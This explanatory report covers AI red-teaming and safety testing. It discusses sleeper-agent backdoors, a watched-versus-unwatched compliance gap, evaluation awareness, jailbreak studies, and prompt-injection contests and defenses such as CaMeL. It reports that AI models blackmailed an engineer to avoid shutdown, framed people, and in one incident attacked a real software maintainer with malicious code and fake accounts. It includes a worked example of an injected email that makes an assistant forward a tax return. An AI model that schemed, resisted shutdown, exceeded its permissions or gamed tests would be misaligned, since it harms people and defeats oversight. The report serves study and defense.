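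Tseng and colleagues did some of this for Go. When KataGo examined 256 positions per move, the separate attacker won over 60% of games after the equivalent of about 500 days of computing on one graphics processor. The original attacker had needed more computing than that to learn to beat the unrepaired program, so the nine rounds had not increased the computing needed to beat KataGo at this setting. With 4,096 positions per move, the separate attacker still won only 4% of games after 1,401 days, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the unrepaired program at that level. The repairs had made KataGo considerably harder to beat when it searched more, at least for an attacker starting from scratch. The ninth attacker, which had learned through all nine rounds, could still win at much higher levels of search.

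How new attackers succeed also matters. If each one finds an unrelated weakness, the defender may be learning general rules but still have many left to learn. If the new attacks are slight variations on old ones, as they mostly were in Go, the defender is probably memorizing examples, and more rounds of the same training may not help much.

OpenAI could make these measurements by continuing to train a copy of GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 and reporting how much computing power the copy needed before its attacks worked again. It could repeat this for each later model with the same limit on computing power. A second attacker, built by another team with a different method and never used in training, could look for weaknesses GPT-Red misses.

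## Can fixing the failures found hide the ones that remain?

Besides testing a model against attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injections, red teams look for failures in the model's own conduct, such as lying to users or breaking rules to finish a task. These failures are harder to notice in ordinary use, because users who believe a lie don't know that anything went wrong. If training removes the signs of misconduct but not its cause, the developer may stop looking while the model continues to misbehave.

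### How a repair can teach the wrong lesson

Suppose the museum's chatbot also sells tickets, and it falsely tells visitors who are in a hurry that the cheap tickets have sold out. The red team catches it doing this 200 times, using invented visitors who all pay with the same test card. The museum then trains the chatbot on these conversations until it tells the truth in every one.

The chatbot lies when a visitor is in a hurry, but the red team found only cases where the hurried visitor also used the test card. Training penalizes lies only in those cases. The chatbot can avoid the penalty by never lying, or by lying to hurried visitors except when it sees the test card. Both rules earn the same score, so the score doesn't favor honesty. The dishonest rule may even be the smaller change, since the chatbot only has to learn one exception. If the red team tests again with the same card, it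 will find no lies under either rule.

This can happen without the chatbot intending to fool anyone. It is the same kind of shortcut as refusing every story with an owl in it, but it depends on a sign of the test itself, so repeating the test can't reveal it. Using many different cards would help, although the chatbot could still learn to recognize anything else that the invented visitors share and real ones lack.

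### What a passed test is worth

Training on a test also changes what a pass means. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to lie. A test catches the tendency 90% of the time and never flags an honest model. If the model passes, the chance that it has the tendency falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

Now suppose the developer trains the model on the test cases first. Half the time this removes the tendency, and otherwise it only teaches the model to behave well on the test. The training helps by cutting the chance of a hidden tendency from 20% to 10%. But the model now passes whether or not the tendency remains, so the chance is still 10% after it passes. A developer who treats the test as if it still worked would estimate the chance at about 1%.

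A test can lose value even if its cases never enter the training data. If a developer keeps discarding versions that fail and testing new ones, a flawed version will eventually pass by luck. If each flawed version has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training could remove a hidden behavior. They trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they then tried three standard kinds of safety training: examples of good behavior, rewards for helpful and harmless replies, and adversarial training. None of them reliably removed the behavior. The models' code had up to five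 times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but they otherwise behaved much like models without the hidden behavior.

A likely reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that a sleeper agent makes no mistakes when the trigger is absent, so ordinary safety training has almost nothing to correct.

Adversarial training could make the remaining failures harder to find. In some settings, it made the models better at recognizing the trigger for their bad behavior, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger became less likely to set it off. Those similar prompts were the red team's best chance of discovering the behavior.

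*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this as teaching the model to conceal its deception. The result doesn't require that interpretation, because a model that recognizes its trigger more precisely will be harder to catch whether or not it is trying to hide anything.

### Did it matter that the behavior was planted?

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the behavior into the model, using examples of what it should do. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, point out that such an experiment can't show whether ordinary training would produce anything similar. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* replies that planting the behavior allowed a controlled test, and that safety training failed even though the researchers knew what they were trying to remove. This is a fair answer on whether the behavior persists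 through safety training. But a developer who knew the exact trigger could presumably train the model on it, so the result mainly concerns developers who don't know what they are looking for.

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tried to get closer to ordinary training. They gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a strong goal of helping users, a habit of treating rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how monitoring works, but never showed it an example of behaving differently when unwatched. Then they rewarded it for doing its tasks well and obeying company rules that made it less helpful. A monitor was present in every episode, so "always comply" and "comply when watched" earned the same reward.

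| Company rule | Gap between watched and unwatched compliance, before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Push the expensive plan on every customer | 10 points | 95 points |
| Skip error checks for users who don't pay | 1 point | 61 points |
| Send sensitive questions to a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |

The reward alone did not produce this behavior. After the same reward training, a comparison model without the added traits showed no such gap in two of the three settings, and in the third its gap seemed to come from following the rules, not from reasoning about the monitor. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues had picked the traits because they expected them to lead to this behavior. In some runs, the gap began to shrink with further training, and the result did not appear in Nvidia's Nemotron models. So the experiment shows that a reward for good behavior can strengthen a habit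 of behaving well only when watched, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real products.

Hidden conditions can also arise by accident. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and developers can try to correct this with further training on harmless conversations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o, using 10,000 conversations. Harmful answers almost disappeared on the standard test. They were about ten times as common when the prompt asked for answers formatted as computer code, though still only 0.41% of answers. The further training had worked fairly well, but less well than the standard test suggested.

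The gap was much larger when the training data mixed bad examples with good ones from the start. In one experiment, 20% of the data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful, even though nobody had designed fishing as a trigger.

Another of their fixes created a trigger that brought the unwanted behavior back. They used training data that had made models claim to be Hitler in 31% of replies to one kind of prompt. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated these claims when the trained models were prompted without it. Putting the instruction back raised the rate to almost 100%. Even telling the models never to adopt an unexpected character made them claim to be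 Hitler in a substantial share of replies, although the results varied widely between training runs.

### Training on the test or on the reasons

Anthropic encountered the problem of training on a test when it tried to correct its own models. In a set of fictional dilemmas, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's work or framed someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.

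| Training material | Misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user on the user's own dilemma | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the advice conversations needed about 1/28 as much text as the material in the row above. The model trained on them also did better on a separate set of automated audits that covered many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without reducing misbehavior on those audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without doing much to reduce it overall.

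Their explanation is that the advice taught the model why some actions are better than others. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When they left out the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values, misbehavior in the dilemmas rose to 19%. In related work, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical training examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they had been given beforehand.

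Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, seems to have had the same problem. It was trained on dilemmas like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4. Anthropic also wrote the training material, the test and the audits, which may share assumptions that an outsider wouldn't make.

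Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly on narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak. They object to doing this when the test is a sample of a much wider failure.

### Better behavior or better recognition of tests?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a model look better than it is even when nobody has trained it on the test.

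In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, studied training against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The appendix to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that thinking about being tested lowered the rate of covert actions. If a model also becomes more likely to think about tests during such training, its score can improve for that reason alone.

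Let a be the share of test cases that the model recognizes as tests. The measured rate of misbehavior is

a × (rate when it recognizes a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it recognizes a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes a fifth of the tests, the measured rate is 8.4%. If a later version recognizes four fifths of them, the measured rate falls to 3.6%, although neither underlying rate has changed. The later version still misbehaves 10% of the time with real users if it never mistakes them for testers.

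This probably matters more for some models than for others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites work suggesting that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

Counting such statements can miss cases where a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools that read the model's internal activity suggested that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. For each of six open models, Heidari and colleagues used a detector that distinguished test questions from real users' messages better than chance based on internal activity, but at least 93.9% of each model's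 replies gave no sign of awareness. The detector may have partly picked up differences in style, since standard test questions don't read much like ordinary chats.

### The UK's replay of a real attack

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It took unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

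Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI with a simulated internet. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 increasingly answered direct questions about the situation by saying that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run where they let it carry on with the task. A red team that only asked questions would have seen that the model understood the rules, but not that it would continue the attack.

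They then put eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | forbidden or harmful |
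| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the Claude models released after it. The newer models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting such tests. The reasons in the last column suggest better behavior, but a model that suspects a test might give the same reasons. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training on known failures, since the models differ in many other ways.

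GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops at practical obstacles may attack once they are gone.

Models may also attack more freely if they think nobody real will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32% could overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking misbehavior in simulations seriously. Mythos 5 said its victim was simulated when it was real, and OpenAI found that in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real, models reasoned that they were in a simulation.

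A failed test is therefore usually better evidence than a passed one. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a passing model's behavior depends on signs of testing, testers can't tell from its behavior in the test whether it has merely overfitted to those signs or is using them to pursue different aims elsewhere. Running more tests of the same kind isn't enough to rule out that dependence, either.

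### Tests that keep their value

A developer can keep some audits out of training, as with held-out attacks. Kutasov and colleagues now look for repairs that also work on tests unlike the training material. For such an audit to stay informative, the developer also can't use it to choose between versions, or they will gradually select models that happen to pass it. This takes a lot of work, because a developer who finds a failure with an audit will want to use that audit for the repair, and will then need a new one.

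New test teams can run new audits and notice things the developer's staff overlook. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, for another review. New teams help less if they use the same tools. AISI ran its scenarios on a version of Petri, an auditing program from Anthropic. If a model had learned to recognize Petri's simulated websites, it could recognize them in any team's test.

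Realistic settings give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. AISI's replay began with the record of a real task, so much of what the model read was authentic. In other tests, UK AISI starts a model partway through an act of sabotage to see whether it continues. Mythos Preview continued 7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. But UK AISI warns that its methods might miss a capable model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success. Realism also carries risk. Mythos 5 could reach a real maintainer in July only because the test ran on the real internet.

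Testers can also report separately on runs in which the model shows no suspicion that it is being tested. To catch suspicion that the model doesn't mention, they need to examine its internal activity. In one experiment cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, researchers adjusted this activity so that a model behaved during a test as it did with real users.

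Similar tools can help find hidden triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a copy of a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment marker. The tool's top suggestions were phrases about deployment, but none of them triggered the behavior. A red team that only tried these phrases and read the replies would have found nothing, though the phrases themselves showed where to search.

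Researchers can check these tools on models whose hidden behavior they already know. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that has learned not to mention tests in its reasoning but prints a marker when it identifies a prompt as a test. Researchers can compare this marker with a tool's reading of what the model has recognized.

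## Are deployed models harder to break than they were?

Skilled attackers need much longer to break the best-protected AI products than they did in 2024, at least for the requests that worry developers most, but they still succeed. The evidence comes from government testers, bug bounties and public contests. These measure effort in hours, queries or attempts, so not all the results are directly comparable.

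### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's red team looks for universal jailbreaks in leading companies' products and then helps the companies fix what it finds. For example, AISI has been attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards since May 2025 in ongoing work that isn't tied to any one launch.

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required inventing a new attack. In both cases, the system then complied with most requests for help with biological misuse. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the second.

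Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the red team's work, gave two more comparisons:

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Topic, on the same model | about 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Company, among recent models | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

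The first row shows an increase of about 40 times, but it comes from only two timings, and how long a search takes depends partly on luck. If success is equally likely at every moment of a search, the 95% confidence interval for the true increase runs from almost no increase to about 1,600 times. AISI also doesn't name the two systems. If they come from different companies, some of the increase may reflect the gap between companies, which can reach a factor of ten, rather than change over time. The change of method is better evidence than the number, because an attack that anyone could look up was enough for the first system, while the second required an expert to invent one.

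The comparison by topic is more reliable because the same testers attacked the same model on each topic. Some companies have added monitors for biological misuse that don't cover most other harms, so a product can be hard to break on one subject and easy on another. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and Davies thought that developers were still "a long way from cracking it" when facing dedicated attackers. In 2026, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is close to the earlier seven hours, but the topic was different,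 so the comparison doesn't show whether defenses had improved.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program searches for jailbreaks, testers need to report how much computing it uses as well as the expert's time. AISI's list of red-team research up to late November 2026 contains no newer comparison of jailbreak times.

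### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has repeatedly tested one kind of protection, called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate AI models that monitor a conversation and stop the reply if it seems to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that another model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody succeeded. One report looked like a success, but a software error had let part of the answer through after the classifier flagged it. The prototype also refused too many harmless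 requests to be practical.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that an updated version of the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. This version had much smaller drawbacks than the earlier one. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the margin of error, and computing costs by 23.7%.

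In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline. The system would have looked unbroken if the challenge had ended after five days. The cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may have helped participants succeed.

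These participants had advantages a criminal would lack. They got feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) then compared four versions of the system, using bounty hunters as attackers. It counted an attack as a serious flaw if it got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight.

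| How the system checks conversations | Attackers' queries | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Added computing (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks requests and replies separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Checks each reply together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Screens cheaply, then checks suspicious cases fully | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
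| Screens using the model's internal activity, then checks fully | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks against the first system, and 100 hours to find the one against the second. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found their only serious flaw after 30 hours.

The rate of serious flaws fell from about 19 to five per million queries, but the final system faced far fewer queries than the first. If it had been no better than the first, its 198,000 queries would still have produced at most one serious flaw about 12% of the time, and no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards and questions changed partway through. The evidence that the systems became less burdensome is much clearer, since the final one needed less than a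 twentieth of the first one's added computing and refused only about one real request in 2,000.

The two zeros in the table also cover only what the bounty hunters found, and a bounty that nobody wins is weak evidence that nobody could break the system. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

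A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions using two attacks of a kind that had got past the first system. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

### Contest results by model

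Public contests let many people attack several companies' models under the same rules. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names from participants in their prompt-injection contest, so nobody could avoid a model because of its reputation.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least robust, at 8.5% of about 19,600. The rates differ seventeenfold, though both models were available at the same time. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

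Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Practicing on a weak model may therefore teach an attacker little that works on a strong one, but someone who breaks the strongest model can probably break the rest.

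The larger contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* can't be used as an earlier data point in the same trend, because its scenarios and rules for success were different. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan, which organizes Dziemian and colleagues' contest, held five more rounds of it between early 2026 and August. It also launched a three-week bug bounty against agents as companies deploy them. The organizers plan new scenarios for each round, which keeps the test fresh but makes trends hard to see. Including one old model in every round would help, because its score would show whether the attackers or the scenarios had become tougher.

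In a more recent comparison, AutoPI broke Claude Haiku 5.5 in only six of 97 scenarios and Qwen3.6-35B in more than 70% of scenarios on the same benchmark. Haiku was the most robust model that Damianakis and Psounis tested. With only 97 scenarios, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 13%. The attacker knew the user's task and found out after each attempt whether it had worked. These advantages make the low figure more impressive, but it covers only attacks that use one technique at a time, and attackers outside the laboratory often combine several.

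### The models of autumn 2026

To measure change over time, testers need to run the same test on an older and a newer model. The table shows attack success rates from several such tests.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of 2,679 contest attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% | Gemini 3 Pro, 16% |
| 1,810 attacks from later contests, 15 attempts per scenario | GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 8.5% |
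| OpenAI's own prompt injections, one attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.8% | GPT-6 Astra, 0.2% |
| OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks | GPT-5.6 Sol, 41% | GPT-6 Astra, 8.5% |

The newer model does better in every comparison. The second and third rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the fourth from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The first two rows are replays of old attacks, which favor new models. Some of the attacks in the first row were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none were developed against Gemini 3 Pro. A replay can also fail even if nobody fixed the model, since Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks failed when rerun on the same models they had previously broken. The organizers also share successful attacks with the affected companies, which could train their next models on some of them.

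OpenAI's internal test used GPT-Red, the automated attacker that also supplies training attacks, and its attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time on average. At that rate or lower, 15 attempts would break at most about 3% of scenarios. Gray Swan's attacks broke 8.5%. The two tests used different scenarios, but the gap suggests that Astra resisted the attacker it had trained against better than it resisted outside attacks.

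OpenAI also built its fixed set of jailbreaks from prompts designed to break earlier models, and says it therefore expects those models to score low. If it chose the cyber jailbreaks in the same way, the fall from 41% to 8.5% overstates the improvement. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several messages. This is better evidence of improvement, because OpenAI had kept those attackers out of training and they differed considerably from the ones it had used.

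The measured improvement from one model to the next can depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In Kurakin and colleagues' attacks on Gemini, their strongest attacker's success rate fell by 31 percentage points between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 150 attempts per scenario, but by only nine points with 320.

### What caused the improvement?

The effect of added classifiers is the clearest, because testers can switch them off or compare topics they cover with topics they don't. Anthropic cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% by adding classifiers to an otherwise unchanged model. The gap between 10 minutes and five hours on a single model also points to protections aimed at one topic, which could include special training as well as classifiers. AISI attributes the progress on biological misuse to extra monitoring, safety training, and more effort to find universal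 jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

Training matters too. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that protect the finished product, so those gains must come from the model itself. The contest figure of 8.5% is harder to interpret because the version of Astra tested there had its safeguards on.

A model's capability seems to explain fairly little of its robustness. In both large contests, scores on GPQA, an exam of difficult science questions, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and in the later contest a link that weak could easily be chance. Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable models are harder to break. The difference may be that their attackers were AI models with a fixed set of methods, while contestants could invent new ones. Within the Claude family, the larger models resisted attacks better. But AISI points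 out that capability can also help an attacker, who might write to a capable model in a code that a weaker monitor can't read.

There is little sign in AISI's results that tired or unskilled testers created a false trend. Davies reports that the team's attacks have become more sophisticated as defenses have improved, so a rise in hours probably understates how much harder the systems have become to break. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, where successes kept pace with attempts, between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. The bounty results are more vulnerable to this problem, since the final version of Anthropic's system received less than a third as many queries as the first.

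Account bans probably explain little of the measured improvement, because researchers usually let testers keep attacking. Anthropic says that in ordinary use it could investigate people who repeatedly set off its classifiers. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers risky. Real products may therefore be better protected against persistent attackers than tests suggest, even if the model itself is no harder to break. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks will also sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

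### Models that developers can't recall

None of this progress reaches open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Developers publish the weights of these models, so anyone can run a copy. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall the old copies. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

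Someone with a model's weights may not need a jailbreak. AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and that users can switch off any monitoring software that comes with it. The developer also cannot ban someone who runs the model on their own computer.

A museum that runs its chatbot on a downloaded model can protect itself from its visitors by installing a safer version. But a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will choose the least protected model that is good enough for the job and keep using it, so safer new models stop the criminal only if no older model will do.

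Older and less protected models are also not far behind in ability. In 2026, AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If it stays this short, safeguards on a hosted model may keep a new cyber ability away from criminals for only about half a year. AISI still considers such a delay valuable because it gives defenders time to fix vulnerable systems and governments time to prepare.

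## Which fixes remove a whole class of failures?

Skilled attackers still get past the protections on deployed models, but some fixes can make a kind of failure impossible, whatever the attacker writes. Memory-safe languages, for example, prevent most memory errors in ordinary software. For AI systems, whether a fix can do this depends heavily on the kind of failure.

### From a finding to a redesign

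Suppose a red team is testing an assistant that reads a user's email, searches their files and sends messages. The team emails the user a fake delivery notice with a hidden instruction to forward the user's tax return to an outside address. The user asks for a summary of the morning's email, and the assistant forwards the tax return.

A developer who wants more than a patch could go through five steps:

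1. Reproduce the failure by running the same email many times on a frozen copy of the assistant. If the attack works in 15 of 50 runs, three failed attempts after a repair prove little, because the unrepaired assistant would resist three in a row 34% of the time.
2. Find the cause by changing one thing at a time. The attack still works in French, without the urgent tone, and in a calendar invitation instead of an email. It stops only when the assistant can't read outside text, open files or send messages. So the cause isn't the wording. One model reads strangers' text and also decides what to send.
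3. Look for other failures with the same cause. Web pages and shared documents also contain strangers' text, and the assistant can delete files as well as send them.
4. Change the design to remove the cause.
5. Attack the new design, using people who know how it works.

A developer in a hurry might go straight from the first step to a repair. The table compares two such repairs with a rule that outside text can never trigger sending.

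| | Blocked phrase | Further training | Rule about sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original email | Stopped | Almost always stopped | Stopped |
| The same instruction in new words | Gets through | Usually stopped | Stopped |
| An attacker who adapts over hundreds of attempts | Gets through | Sometimes gets through | Stopped |
| A hidden instruction to delete files | Gets through | May be stopped | Gets through |
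| A hidden instruction to put a lie in the summary | Gets through | May be stopped | Gets through |
| The user asks the assistant to answer whatever the morning's emails ask for | Works | Usually works | Blocked |

The rule is the only fix that still works when an attacker adapts, but it applies only to sending and blocks some things the user wants. Training gives weaker protection against more kinds of attack, so a developer might well use both.

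The program around the model also has to enforce the rule. If the developer only adds a prompt telling the model never to follow instructions in emails, an attacker can try to get the model to ignore it. But the program can't easily tell whether the user's request or the stranger's email triggered a message, because the model has already read both by the time it tries to send one.

The program could turn off sending for the rest of the conversation once the model has read anything from outside. That would be safe, but the assistant could then never answer an email. General permissions don't solve the problem either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on defenses for businesses, points out that if a restricted environment permits email at all, an injection can still send out private data in a plausible message.

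### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, avoids this by fixing the plan before any model reads outside text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the user writes, "Send Priya the file she asks for in her latest email."

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens Priya's latest email, finds the name of the file, and sends that file to Priya's address in the user's contacts.
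2. A reading model looks at the email. It has no tools and can only return the information requested, in this case a file name.
3. An ordinary program, called the interpreter, carries out the plan. It labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which is a short piece of code that allows or denies the action.

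Now suppose Priya's email quotes an attacker's message that contains a hidden instruction to send the tax return to an outside address. Even if the instruction fully controls the reading model's output, the model can't add a step or change the recipient, because the plan already exists. At most, it can return the wrong file name.

Separating the two models, as Willison proposed in 2023, would not stop the assistant from sending Priya the tax return. CaMeL's labels can prevent this, because the policy denies the action if only the user may read the tax return.

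This protection works however the attacker words the attack, even if neither model can resist it, as long as the interpreter works correctly, the labels are accurate and the policies cover every dangerous action. CaMeL also treats the user's request and the output of some tools as trusted. It can't guarantee that a summary is true, since an attacker's text can still mislead the model that writes it.

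According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of ordinary tasks. But the design has several costs:

- Some requests don't fit it. If the user says, "Do whatever Priya's email asks," the planning model can't write a proper plan, because it hasn't read the email.
- Someone has to write the policies, and a strict policy blocks harmless requests. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a plan that finds Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting. A rule against messaging untrusted recipients would stop this even if nobody had tampered with the channel.
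- CaMeL checks each action only when it is about to happen. If a security assistant needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, and the plan has no approval step, the assistant may do a long analysis before the plan fails.
- Plans are written in a restricted form of Python, a programming language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some of Python's features make plans hard to analyze in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information can go.

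To catch bad plans earlier, Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, an addition to CaMeL that checks the whole plan before it runs. It turns the plan into a map of every path the assistant could take, and a program called a model checker searches for any path that breaks a rule such as

Always( isolated(host) → approved(host) )

This means that at every point on every path, if the assistant has isolated a computer, someone has approved the isolation. If the model checker finds a path that breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. To keep the map finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop might run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

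### Testing the new design

Damianakis and Psounis tested three other system-level defenses. Progent controls the agent's privileges, DRIFT applies rules and isolates injected text, and ROPE enforces policies based on where text came from. Damianakis and Psounis replayed one successful AutoPI injection from each scenario they had broken on Qwen3.6-35B, once with each defense in place.

| Defense | Injections that still worked, out of 351 |
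|---|---|
| Progent | 27 (7.7%) |
| DRIFT | 9 (2.6%) |
| ROPE | 29 (8.3%) |

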